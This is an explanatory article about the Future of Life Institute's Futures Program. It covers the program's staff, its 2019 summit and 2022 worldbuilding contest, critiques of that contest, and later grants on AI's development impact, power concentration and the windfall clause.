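# The Future of Life Institute's Futures Program: origins, rationale and staff

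## The program, its place in the Future of Life Institute, and its staff

The Futures Program is the branch of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that works on the good outcomes that technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), could bring and on how to reach them. FLI is a nonprofit known mostly for warning about extreme risks from AI. It launched the program in 2023, after several years of occasional exercises in imagining desirable futures, including a public contest in 2022.

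Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University. The institute funds research, holds conferences, publishes open letters, and lobbies the US government, the European Union and the United Nations. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to start its research grants, and by 2021, when it received a very large gift of cryptocurrency, FLI had an endowment of about $666 million. Its best-known letter, from March 2023, asked AI developers to stop work for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4. Another, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can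 be done safely.

Those letters represent one half of FLI's purpose. The institute's *Our mission* commits it to steering technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks", and to supporting the "institutions and visions" that good futures would need. FLI had professed the hopeful half for years before the 2023 launch gave it a team of its own. FLI's opening event in 2014 was a panel on the benefits and risks of technology, and an older wording of the mission, which survives in the Partnership on AI's *Future of Life Institute* entry, already included "developing optimistic visions of the future".

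In *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, a podcast episode the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 11 July 2024, the program's director, Emilia Javorsky, explained the division using FLI's original logo. She recalled that it showed a tree, dead on one side and green with leaves on the other, and said the Futures team is the leafy side.

### Aim and methods

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Futures* page, the program aims to guide humanity towards the benefits that "transformative technologies" make possible. Under its plan, the team first explores possible futures through storytelling, worldbuilding, scenario planning, research and forecasting. It then looks for routes from the present to the better ones, and tries to identify the policies, decisions and institutions that each route requires and how to deliver them.

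Some of these tools are standard in business and government. Scenario planners prepare for several different futures at once, and forecasters assign probabilities to events. Worldbuilding comes from fiction, where novelists and game designers construct detailed, internally consistent imaginary worlds. FLI uses it to explore possible futures of the real world.

Javorsky described on the Future of Life Institute podcast how her team combines the three in a method it was developing into a course. Participants start from a scenario in which it is 2045, the world has advanced AI, people have solved certain problems, and things have gone well. They explain how that happened by filling in a timeline from the present to that world. Some events on the timeline may look very unlikely, but Javorsky thinks the exercise still gives people hope because they finish with a viable path to a future they would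 like to live in.

That is a claim about motivation and should not be read as a claim about probability. If a timeline depends on five independent events, each with an even chance, the whole timeline has about a 3 percent chance of happening. Adding detail makes an imagined world more vivid but less likely. The method can still identify the events on which everything else depends. Javorsky calls these "levers", and a policy team would want to know about them.

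FLI asks for positive futures, meaning imagined futures that are plausible and that people would want to live in. They need not be predictions or utopias. Javorsky doubts that a utopia for everyone is possible, since one person's utopia is another's dystopia, and as a biologist she adds that monocultures are fragile. She wants a world in which many ways of living remain open. This is a little awkward to reconcile with FLI's wish, on the Future of Life Institute page, for visions of "a future we want to steer towards", because someone has to choose the direction. The program responds by drawing in people from different professions, communities and regions, which broadens the choice but doesn't settle how to decide when they disagree. One of the program's published essays, on an Islamic view of AI, illustrates the difficulty by describing a positive future as one in which people and communities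 can still refuse AI.

### The case for hopeful visions

FLI believes that stories shape what people think about technology, and that many stories warn of bad futures while few offer attractive alternatives. Javorsky says that many people have resigned themselves to a bad future, and that they help bring about the future they fear because they do not invent, build or solve problems. She argues that a believable picture of a better future could change this.

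She gives two explanations for the shortage of such pictures. People pay more attention to threats than to promises, a tendency that evolution would favor and the media exploit. Dystopias are also easier to write, because the author only has to show how something new breaks a world that used to work, whereas a hopeful author has to invent a working world.

Javorsky's main historical example is the 1960s, when, she says, the Apollo program had people excited about science and expecting flying cars. She also admires the paintings of space colonies that NASA's Ames research center commissioned from artists, though the colonies have never been built. The 1960s example is weak because Javorsky herself points to the high investment in science at the time, and a well-funded space program is as likely to produce enthusiasm as to result from it.

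Javorsky pointed out that the 1960s were tense years too, and said that when existing methods are failing, the only way out is to imagine something radically different. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, welcomed this as an answer to the objection, which he often hears, that imagining better futures is a distraction when the world has so many problems. Docker then asked whether people can say what they want at all. Javorsky conceded that humans are "terrible" at this, but said they do know which problems they would like to be rid of, such as disease or a lack of clean energy, and that work can start there.

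Javorsky supports both imagining good futures and applying AI to particular problems. She thinks imagining gives people ideas about what is possible, while solving problems shows them that progress can happen. If people can move towards a good future just by picking a problem and applying AI to it, then the visions are helpful rather than necessary, and a funder could skip the storytelling.

Her colleague William Jones starts from a different complaint. In *Realising Aspirational Futures*, Jones (2024) observed that AI companies already make enormous promises, such as curing diseases or ending poverty, and that these promises help drive a race to build ever more powerful systems. Yet nobody has made clear which kinds of AI the promised benefits would require. On this view, the public is already optimistic about AI, but its optimism is not specific enough to check.

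The two complaints are compatible, but they call for different work. If people have lost hope, they need moving stories. But such stories could make matters worse if companies are using vague hopes to justify a dangerous race, and evidence about what AI can and cannot deliver would then be more useful. Jones's version also fits more easily with FLI's warnings, since there would be less reason to accept the risks of general AI systems if narrow ones, built for one kind of task, could provide most of the benefits. Javorsky argues much the same on the podcast, citing AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes) and AI that has helped to find antibiotics.

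### Four lines of work

The program divides its work into four lines:

- **Positive visions.** FLI encourages people to create plausible and hopeful accounts of a future with technology.
- **Traditional religions.** The program helps religious groups to express their own concerns and hopes about AI, on the ground that most people in the world belong to a religion and strategic discussions of AI mostly leave them out.
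- **Power distribution.** This line concerns who will own and control advanced AI, and how to spread its benefits.
- **Resilience.** FLI wants tools, technologies and institutions that can withstand rapid change. Its description of this line is the most general of the four.

Javorsky admits that power distribution at first seems to belong on the dead side of the tree, but argues that the work also has a positive aim, because people need tools and institutions that give them a say before they can choose any future. The Future of Life Institute's *AI’s Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* links the problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which leading AI companies openly aim to build.

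AGI is AI at least as good as humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. FLI's documents word this differently, and the differences matter. The power page describes systems that outperform humans in nearly all tasks of economic and strategic importance. Jones sets the bar at human experts but leaves out physical work, and adds the ability to learn new skills. FLI's *The Windfall Trust* page, which is about mass unemployment, describes AI that is better than humans at all tasks, including all economically valuable work. A system that could beat any lawyer or programmer but could not repair a roof might be AGI for Jones, but it would not meet the Windfall Trust wording. Part of the program's case does not depend on any of these definitions, since Javorsky thinks existing kinds of AI are already enough to concentrate power dangerously.

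### Where the program stands within FLI

As of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) divides its work on its home page into four branches: policy and research, futures, communications, and grantmaking. FLI's *Our work* briefly describes each. The policy branch does research and advocacy in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. Communications, which *Our work* calls outreach, informs public debate and encourages people to get involved. Grantmaking funds outside people and organizations whose projects serve FLI's mission.

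The Futures Program overlaps with FLI's work on grantmaking, policy and communications. It has used grants to commission work on its themes. Several remedies that Javorsky favors against concentrated power, such as antitrust enforcement and strict liability for AI companies, are matters for legislators. FLI lists the Pro-Human Assembly, a 2026 project, under both communications and futures.

The Futures Program is also the smallest team at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *Our people* lists 40 staff as of 22 November 2026: 23 in policy, seven in operations and grants, six in communications, three in futures, and the chief executive. Headcount is a rough measure because a small team can direct large grants, but FLI appears to put far more of its own labor into laws and treaties than into visions of the future.

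### The staff

Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's five founders, is now its President and CEO. He shaped FLI's work on positive futures before the Futures Program existed, but he is not a member of the program's team. He also sits on FLI's board, which consists of the five founders.

Emilia Javorsky directs the program. She is a physician-scientist and entrepreneur who develops medical technologies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH* profile, and a scientist and mentor at Harvard's Wyss Institute. Her research aims to make people more resistant to radiation, in the hope that humans will one day travel further into space. She probably held another job at FLI before this one, since an undated speaker page, Long Now Boston's *Emilia Javorsky*, lists her as the institute's Director of Grants & Multistakeholder Engagements. Her favorite argument for regulation comes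 from medicine. She says that before the US Food and Drug Administration set standards, buyers could not tell a safe product from a toxic one. Once every company had to meet the same standards, companies had a reason to make safer products. She sees such rules as part of a good future with technology rather than an obstacle to it.

Anna Yelizarova has managed projects within the program as Special Projects Lead. Her two main projects have been the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s worldbuilding contest, which she led, and the Windfall Trust, a plan for sharing the wealth that AI creates. FLI's *Anna Yelizarova* profile lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Stanford, a master's in communication, and work on scenario planning, worldbuilding and the design of institutions. As a graduate student she studied how people behave in virtual reality and, according to an older FLI biography,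 helped to program and model the virtual worlds for the experiments. The Foresight Institute's *Anna Yelizarova* page lists a talk she gave in France in 2022 on worldbuilding with AI.

Yelizarova's present position is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed her in the Futures team on 28 September 2026, but her name was gone by 22 November. Her profile was still online on 8 October, but it looks out of date. It describes her as leading the Windfall Trust, whereas *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Brown as the trust's founder and chief executive. *The Missing Institution*, an essay published by the trust, gives her title as founding researcher. She may have left FLI in the autumn of 2026, but a change to a staff list is weak evidence for that.

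With Yelizarova off the list, the program has three staff members, and the other two both work mainly with religious communities. William Jones, an associate, leads the program's religions project. The Future of Life Institute's *William Jones* profile lists a first-class degree in English from Cambridge in 2021. Brian J. A. Boyd, the US faith liaison, supports American religious communities as they respond to AI. He studied philosophy and theology at Notre Dame and Oxford, and the Future of Life Institute's *Brian J. A. Boyd* profile also connects him with the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics and a Catholic research institute at the University of Southern California.

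## The 2019 summit and the 2022 worldbuilding contest

FLI tried out worldbuilding four years before it launched the Futures Program. From 28 to 31 March 2019 it held the Augmented Intelligence Summit at a retreat center in Scotts Valley, California. The Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* describes the event as an experiment. The organizers' hypothesis was that a group could inclusively develop a "collective, concrete, realistic vision of a positive AI future" that would be useful to policymakers, companies and researchers.

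The participants worked on an imaginary Earth of 2045 with advanced AI. The organizers first named it Planet 7. Gronlund (2019), in *AIS Program*, called it Earth 2045 and warned participants that its features were "not predictions, nor necessarily goals".

On the first evening, groups of five to seven were to invent a character and imagine a day in that person's life. The next morning, about 15 groups would each take one part of society, such as healthcare, education or democratic processes, and work out what it would look like and how it got that way. All the participants would then combine the results into a single timeline and look for conflicts. In the afternoon, "red teams" would attack the imagined world while "blue teams" defended it. On the third day, participants would play inhabitants of that world pursuing goals and find out whether they succeeded, much as in Dungeons & Dragons.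 They would then pitch real projects to one another and present them on the last morning.

The summit was a weak experiment. The published plans included no result that would have counted against the hypothesis, and experts given four days to build a world will almost certainly succeed. The summit tested inclusiveness least well, because FLI aimed it at leaders in policy, research and business, charged $495 for tuition, and drew its featured speakers from American and British institutions.

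Several FLI policy initiatives began at the 2019 summit, according to the Future of Life Institute's January 2022 announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, which does not name them. Aguirre gave one example the following month in a podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The summit's participants imagined AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, the legal duty that doctors and lawyers have to act in their client's interest. Such assistants would work only for their user and never secretly for a company. Aguirre said the idea had led to two published papers and to initiatives that FLI was thinking about, and he doubted that he and his colleagues would have had it otherwise.

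One idea, two papers and some plans do not amount to several initiatives already under way. But the idea, a loyal AI assistant, did last. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2024, Javorsky named it among the projects she hoped people would propose to the institute.

### The worldbuilding contest

The contest opened on 1 January 2022. FLI announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, and gave four goals. It wanted to encourage people to think more positively about the future, and to find ideas for policies and for projects it could run or fund. It also hoped to meet collaborators from outside its usual circle, especially artists and writers, and to improve the way it talked about risk.

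Entrants had to describe a positive future set in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years. Under the ground rules, AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not dystopian. On the podcast, Yelizarova defined AGI as AI that is at least human level at every task, one of FLI's more demanding definitions, and said FLI chose 2045 because most people alive today could expect to see it.

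Each team wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for every year, and two short stories about a day in someone's life. It also produced an original piece of art, music or video and answered 14 questions, including how its world kept AGI safe, how it avoided an arms race, and whether wealth was more or less equal than in 2022.

FLI advertised a prize fund of at least $100,000. The listed prizes, from $20,000 for first place down to $1,000 for fourth, add up to $60,000, and the judges could award another $10,000 at their discretion. Aguirre said a five-person team would receive double, to encourage people to work together. Doubling every prize would bring the maximum to $140,000, the figure the magazine IEEE Spectrum gave in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022).

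About 500 people or teams registered, according to The Millennium Project (2022), a futures research group that won one of the fourth prizes. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* reports 144 finished entries by 352 people in 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists, invited public comments, and announced the winners on 30 June.

The worlds differed greatly. IEEE Spectrum described one by Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, in which an AGI called TAI connects to nearly every human brain and runs a currency that people earn by doing good. A team from Nairobi imagined more than 1,000 AGIs that people had raised like children, and "digital nations" that anyone could join from anywhere. Researchers from two Cambridge centers won a second prize with a world called Meraki, which CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarizes. In Meraki, a network of AI systems called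 Cores, with its main computer under Antarctica, coordinates much of human society. A new United Nations agency employs humans and AIs to make sure the central system considers many cultures' values.

### The argument for positive visions

FLI's reasoning starts from an analogy with individual lives. Aguirre said that people set themselves long-term goals, such as a career or a family, and live differently because of them. He argued that societies could do the same but have lately mostly let technology and markets carry them along. He accepted that the real 2045 will not match anyone's plan, but thought that a society with a goal would still get closer to that goal than a society without one. The analogy is loose because a person can choose a career without asking everyone else, while a society has to agree on its future, and Yelizarova admitted that even agreeing is "a huge, huge challenge".

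The next step in the argument is that people rarely imagine good futures in any detail. Aguirre compared society to a parent, who has to imagine the accidents that could befall a child but would miss the child's opportunities by thinking about nothing else. Yelizarova, like Javorsky, thought hopeful worlds were harder to write than dystopias because they need answers to today's hardest problems.

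That difficulty is supposed to make the exercise useful. If entrants must explain how a good world avoided an AI arms race, their explanation may contain a policy that someone could try now. Aguirre thought that people who start from the present tend to imagine only small changes, while jumping to 2045 lets them imagine larger ones. He also valued concrete detail. Once a character gets into a self-driving car, the writer has to decide who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on people.

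Finally, FLI worried that a vivid warning makes people react to the possibility of disaster and ignore how likely it is, so that they may reject a technology altogether. It argued that reassuring people that much can be done to reduce the danger does not help enough, because they will accept a risk only if they know what they stand to gain. FLI therefore wanted to pair its warnings with attractive pictures of a future with AI, and hoped the 2022 contest would supply them. This position became harder to hold after FLI itself called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence.

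### Star Trek and the evidence about stories

FLI's whole case depends on stories affecting the real world. Its main example, in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, is the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s, especially Star Trek. FLI maintains that such stories can prompt innovation and change how a society sees technology, but it names no invention that came from Star Trek and cites no study.

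*Star Trek* also cannot explain the Apollo program, because it first aired in 1966, five years after President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, though the series may well have drawn later viewers into science. Javorsky's other examples are H. G. Wells's *Things to Come*, the film *Avatar*, and the paintings of space colonies that she places in the Apollo era. They show that people can make hopeful art about technology. To find out whether such art changes technology, a historian would also have to count the hopeful stories that had no effect.

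FLI concedes that technology has not yet fulfilled its promise to solve the world's most pressing problems, and it takes this as a reason to produce more hopeful stories. But Star Trek has been around for nearly 60 years, so the obstacle may be something other than a lack of such stories.

The statistics FLI published about the contest count teams, countries and people. They don't test the claim that hopeful stories change what the public believes, let alone what engineers build. FLI could have gathered some evidence by asking entrants about their expectations before and after they built their worlds, or by showing some readers a hopeful story, others a warning, and others both. Rapple told IEEE Spectrum that the work was uplifting, and a speaker on the Future of Life Institute podcast about the winning worlds called worldbuilding "really useful". Their testimony doesn't test the claim either,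 and both had finished a long and difficult task that most of those who registered did not complete, so they were likely to think well of it.

### Objections on the Effective Altruism Forum

The forum's readers knew a good deal about AI risk, and several disliked the contest. Their complaints, posted below the Future of Life Institute's announcement, began with the ground rules. Some expected AGI to lead within a few years to a singularity, a point at which AI improves so fast that the world soon becomes unrecognizable. They considered it contradictory for a world to have had AGI for five years and still have three familiar great powers. A user called Czynski argued that an AGI able to improve itself would transform everything within months, and probably weeks.

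Aguirre, who had helped write the rules, replied that he wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". FLI had changed one big thing and kept the rest of the world recognizable, and it hoped to try more radical assumptions later. He added that a fast transition was not certain. At the time, Metaculus, a forecasting site he co-founded, put the chance that the transition would take more than 60 months at about 20 percent.

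Another commenter used arithmetic to show how the rules could hold. In one well-known account of a slow transition, the world economy doubles in eight years before it ever doubles in two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9 percent a year. If growth reaches this rate halfway through the eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, four years of the first doubling remain. The two-year doubling follows, so at least six years pass before anything like a singularity. Czynski answered that even this much growth would upend world politics.

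The charge of outright contradiction therefore fails, because the rules describe a world that is possible, though unlikely. Aguirre himself cited a forecast that put the chance of the slow transition alone at one in five, and the further conditions of no major wars and a balance between the great powers make the whole scenario less likely.

The rules were also open to interpretation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, asked whether an entrant could meet the requirement for a balance of power between governments by giving all real power to an AGI that lets the old governments go on making decisions because humans like it that way. Jackson Wagner, a forum member who had no connection with FLI and later entered the contest, thought this was just the kind of answer FLI wanted, and Aguirre agreed with most of Wagner's defense. But such an answer would satisfy only the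 wording of the rule, because the governments would have no real power.

Kokotajlo's main objection was that authors who must reach a happy ending will be tempted to make unrealistic assumptions. Whether AI turns out well depends partly on what people do and partly on facts they cannot change, such as how hard it is to make an advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem). If authors set those facts to "easy mode", anyone who copies their policies will be preparing for a world that does not exist.

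He illustrated this with COVID. If a government had asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about the coming pandemic, writers would have made the virus less infectious and less deadly than it was, and the masks, vaccines and public cooperation better. A government that planned from those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do harm but too mild to stop the virus.

Suppose that each infected person infects 1.5 others in the story but three in reality, and that the lockdown prevents 40 percent of infections. In the story the figure falls to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. In reality it falls only to 1.8, so the epidemic keeps growing while people suffer all the harms of the lockdown. The policy works in the story only because the author assumed a lower infection rate, which an author cannot control in reality.

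Kokotajlo accepted stories that relied on difficult actions, such as negotiating a very hard treaty, because people can at least work towards a treaty. He advised FLI to explain the distinction to entrants, to mark down entries that ignored it, and above all to warn anyone who meant to learn from the results. Aguirre said he totally agreed that the interesting successes were those that came from "agency rather than luck", and promised to consider changing the rules. On 21 January, FLI added a note to explain that the rules were meant to turn entrants' attention to how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power, but it did not ask entrants to keep the uncontrollable facts realistic.

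The entries largely support what Kokotajlo said. Wagner, by then a finalist, returned to the thread and reported that many contestants did not seem to realize that alignment was difficult at all. The worlds described above fit that report. Rapple's TAI is not under human control, but it says it loves every soul, and people trust it. The Nairobi team's AGIs acquire a human-like moral sense because people bring them up kindly. In Meraki, a large increase in research funding from the late 2020s makes AGI safe. Governments could choose to spend that money, but nobody controls whether it would be enough.

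Wagner admitted that his own story was partly on easy mode. His world becomes wiser by adopting prediction markets (in which people bet on future events) and other new ways of making decisions, and he had made this look effortless. He thought it would really be a long shot that took many people's hard work, which he hoped the story would inspire. His is a milder fault by Kokotajlo's standard, since people can campaign for new institutions. Wagner was also surprised by how gloomy many of the stories were about big corporations and the climate. Even with a prize for hopeful worlds, quite a few authors apparently found them hard to write, which somewhat supports FLI's view that people lack practice.

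Unlike the contest, the summit had a partial remedy for easy mode. Its red teams were there to attack the imagined world, and its players could fail at what they attempted, while contest entrants faced only judges and public comments. Shahar Avin, the Cambridge researcher who ran the summit's role-play, has since described workshops, scenarios and role-plays as perhaps the most promising tools for exploring the future, provided they are realistic and draw on data (Avin 2024).

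Czynski went further than Kokotajlo and rejected the use of fiction altogether. An author can make any policy succeed, so its success in a story is no evidence that it would work, and Czynski thought it harmful for FLI to choose projects on that basis. Wagner replied that a detailed and unlikely story can still be a good description of a goal. He pointed to the business plans of ambitious startups, such as one that sets out to build a private rocket and ends up planning to colonize Mars.

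Both are right about different uses of a story. A story can suggest an idea that people then examine on other grounds. This happened with the fiduciary assistant, whose merits do not depend on anything that took place on Earth 2045. For FLI's policy work, the objection is a warning against skipping that examination. It applies more strongly to using stories in public messaging, where the audience sees the imagined future but not the examination. Czynski called this lying, because any truly good future would seem strange and frightening to people today. That is too strong, since FLI presented the worlds as fiction and said in the trailer for its podcast about the eight top entries that it was not endorsing any of them, but hearing eight happy endings still gives listeners no sense of how unlikely each one is.

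Wagner also pointed out that the most realistic route to a good 2045 might be one that FLI would not want to publish, such as a small group of scientists secretly controlling the first AGI. Contestants who wanted to win would then write about international cooperation even if they thought it less likely to work. Nobody in the thread solved this problem.

### Tomorrow's AI

Tomorrow's AI, an interactive website that FLI released in August 2025, takes a different approach. FLI describes it as 13 research-based scenarios of how advanced AI could change the world "for better or worse", and invites visitors to decide for themselves which paths humanity should take. FLI does not present the site as a reply to its critics, and it had published scenarios with bad endings before. Its *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) included a surveillance state that bans some AI research and a humanity that destroys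 itself before it can build a superintelligence.

Including bad scenarios makes comparison possible. A reader of a contest entry learns that a world adopted some institution and that things went well, but cannot tell whether the institution made the difference. If two scenarios start from the same facts and diverge at one decision, the reader can at least see how much the author thinks that decision matters, and can argue with that judgment. Including bad scenarios does not guarantee realism, however, because an author can exaggerate the dangers as easily as understate them.

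## Grants, power concentration and the Windfall Trust

In February 2024 the Futures Program began paying researchers to study whether AI does for people what stories and scenarios suggest it might. It published two requests for proposals (public calls for projects on a stated problem) and offered $15,000 for each project it chose.

### The two calls of February 2024

The first call concerned the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that all UN member states adopted in 2015. FLI picked the four on poverty, health, energy and climate. Each applicant had to choose one goal, or a narrower target within it, measure AI's effect on it so far, and project that effect to 2030.

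The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI* followed from Jones's complaint that vague promises of benefit help to drive a corporate race. It adds that knowing what kind of AI the benefits require should affect where the money goes. If existing models are good enough, people should apply them. If the obstacle is a failure to coordinate, better models may not remove it.

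The call for research was a fairer test than the worldbuilding contest because it left open whether AI would speed up progress, slow it down or make no difference. The contest's rules required entrants to imagine a good future in 2045.

The second call asked for designs for global institutions to govern AGI. Jones wrote that the world might be stable with no AGI projects, a single global project, or several monitored ones. Applicants had to design an institution that could help bring about at least one of these situations, and explain how it would limit the risks and spread the benefits. FLI worried that people assume such governance is impossible because nobody has explained clearly how it could work.

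On 11 July the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 awards totalling $240,000, chosen from 130 entrants in 39 countries. Ten went to studies of the UN goals, on subjects such as maternal mortality, health care in Nigeria, and jobs and poverty in Colombia. The other six went to institutional designs, including a treaty against misaligned AGI, a network of publicly funded laboratories, and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run jointly.

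FLI has published eight papers from the ten studies. It concluded that the most important AI projects for solving human problems still lack the recognition and funding they merit. That conclusion is an appeal for money and doesn't establish how much AI has helped. The papers were about ten pages long and due less than four months after FLI chose the winners, so they were never likely to settle that question. Countries that adopt AI early in their hospitals, for example, probably also have more doctors and better equipment, so a researcher who finds fewer deaths in childbirth there will struggle to tell how many lives AI saved.

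A detailed institutional design answers the complaint that nobody has described a workable institution, but it can't show that the United States and China would join one.

### AI vs Cancer

Two years later Javorsky herself examined one of the big promises technology executives often make, that superintelligent AI will cure cancer. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, the Center for Humane Technology's interview with her, explains that this claim is powerful because, if it is true, anyone who slows the technology down is letting people die.

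In *AI vs Cancer*, which FLI published in March 2026, Javorsky argues that AI can speed up cancer research but that the promises go well beyond the evidence. According to FLI's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she thinks the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives matter more than a shortage of intelligence. She sees realistic uses for AI in developing drugs, running clinical trials and reducing medical bureaucracy.

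For any hard problem, the essay suggests first asking whether a lack of intelligence is holding it up. If so, the next question is whether today's AI can already help. Otherwise, one should look for the real obstacle.

If a new treatment takes ten years to reach patients, three for discovery and seven for trials and approval, an AI that made discovery instantaneous would save only three years. A more capable AI might also shorten trials and approval, and Javorsky's own list of realistic uses includes trials and bureaucracy. Her argument is strongest where the delay depends on patients' biology, because doctors who want to know how many patients survive for five years have to wait five years, however capable the AI is.

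FLI has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to stop the race to superintelligence, but the argument depends on facts about medicine that other people can check. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, who is outside FLI, agreed with much of the essay, especially its objection to the belief that technology alone will solve such problems. FLI also kept using popular messages, and *New AI vs. Cancer essay + meme contest* (mmfli, 2026) invited people to spread the essay's ideas through memes.

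### How AI could concentrate power

On the day FLI announced the 16 grants, it released a podcast episode in which Javorsky described several kinds of power that AI could concentrate in very few hands. The winners of the AI race could take a huge share of the world's capital. They could also gain political power, and she says they already lobby against rules for AI. Their products could hold people's attention and, in the case of AI companions, influence their emotions.

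The biggest change would be in who controls labor. Companies have always needed workers, who can quit or go on strike. If AI can do the work, one company could own a large part of the workforce.

Javorsky thinks none of this requires AGI, because AI only has to be good enough to replace many workers or influence many voters. She also thinks a private company could run a surveillance state, and that it might extend across national borders.

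Docker asked whether the companies were simply giving consumers what they wanted. Javorsky replied on the Future of Life Institute podcast that none of the companies yet had a viable business model. That doesn't answer the question, because people can want a product that loses money. A better answer is that each customer chooses a useful product and has almost no effect on who ends up with power, so millions of people can help create a monopoly that none of them wanted.

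Many people think open models are the solution. A company that releases a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) lets anyone download the model, run it and adapt it. Javorsky wants models to be as open as safety allows, and says open models have been a great help to academics, including those who study AI safety. But she gives several reasons why they are not enough:

- Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so few organizations can make one.
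- Large technology companies became dominant even though plenty of open-source software was available.
- Openness can be a business strategy. Meta could pick up outsiders' improvements for free, and a free model also hurts rivals that sell theirs.
- It is harder to hold anyone liable for harm once a model is open, and users can remove its safeguards.

Her first reason shows that open weights spread the use of a model more widely than they spread control over the next one. Wider use still has some value, because a hospital with its own copy can keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. But the hospital has no say in what the developer builds next.

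Javorsky would prefer many companies to build specialized AI for particular problems in science, manufacturing, education and climate. She expects this to produce more competition and more useful inventions than a race between a few companies to build a superhuman general system, which she considers the worst case for power concentration. But specialized AI does not guarantee that power will be spread widely. Her favorite example, AlphaFold, came from Google DeepMind, one of the companies in that race, and a single company could own many specialized systems.

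### The power-concentration grants

The podcast also advertised a much larger request for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to $4 million in total. The institute expected most projects to need between $100,000 and $500,000. It invited work on publicly controlled AI, assistants loyal to their users, new ways to redistribute income, and legal remedies against abuses of power. It discouraged projects that would hand power to AI systems or that treated democratization as merely making AI widely available.

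FLI chose 13 projects and has published summaries of nine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup planned to investigate how AI companies gain influence. Another team planned to build an index of the risk that AI will make governments more authoritarian. The Institute for Security and Technology planned to determine when American agencies should let national security affect antitrust decisions about AI. The Center for AI Safety planned its own call for research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open models, which addresses one of Javorsky's worries.

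The largest award went to OpenMined. It was $1,661,750, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation*, more than three times the top of the expected range. OpenMined proposed a system in which news organizations, research institutions and other data owners keep their material on their own computers. An AI company would send a query, the owner would process it locally, and the company would pay for each answer. Owners could refuse uses they disliked, which they can't do once a company has copied their data.

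OpenMined's prototype comes closest to the new tools and institutions that Javorsky asked for on the podcast. Most of the other eight projects aim to describe, measure or forecast the problem. That is reasonable for a new field, and FLI said it wanted to learn who was working on the subject. But none of the nine is a plan to build a public AI system or a loyal assistant.

### Present problems and plural futures

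These grants bear on Docker's two objections to the program's hopeful visions. One was that present problems should come first. Javorsky replied that hard times call for radically different ideas, which is a reason to imagine the future but doesn't settle how much a funder should spend on imagining it. The program's budget is a better reply, because two years after the worldbuilding contest, FLI offered about 40 times the contest's advertised prize fund for work on poverty, illness, climate, governance and power.

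The other objection was that people cannot say what future they want. Javorsky proposed starting from the problems they want to be rid of, and the UN goals suit this approach because every member state has accepted them. But people who agree on a problem may still disagree about the solution. Javorsky's own list includes clean and plentiful energy, which she says nuclear power already offers, before adding that this is "a separate conversation". Many people who want clean energy do not want a nuclear plant. Docker was also thinking of instructions to an AI, where a list of problems can be dangerous because an AI told only to end road deaths could do it by banning cars.

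People also disagree about which future to steer towards, and Javorsky would keep many futures open and let people choose. She fears that AI is leading towards a single culture, because a few companies in and around Silicon Valley decide what their systems treat as good, bad or acceptable. She admits that it is hard to tell how much difference these decisions make without comparable systems built on other data and values.

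Her solution works well for choices that mainly affect the people who make them, but not for choices that affect everybody. One town can give its children AI tutors while the next town bans them. But other countries cannot opt out if one country builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, and nobody will be free to build one during the ban FLI wants, if it gets it. The second call of February 2024 concerned such a choice, since the world cannot have both no AGI projects and several.

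"Many futures" is therefore also a shared vision, though a less demanding one. People would not have to agree on how to live, but they would have to agree on which choices to protect, what to forbid and who enforces the rules. They would also need the means to choose. A community that refuses AI may be unable to compete with businesses that use it, and without other income, its right to refuse will be of little use.

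### The windfall clause

FLI's most ambitious idea for providing such an income starts with a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if AI makes them enormous. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues developed the clause at Oxford in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). They wanted companies to sign early, while such profits were unlikely and the promise would therefore cost little. Javorsky doubts that a company would give up the money once it had it. She compares it to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who has a pure soul and still can't throw the ring into the fire.

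Making the promise early should also make the clause legal. American company directors must act in the company's interest, but courts judge their decisions by what they were worth when they were made. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time for the head of a small company, though they later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

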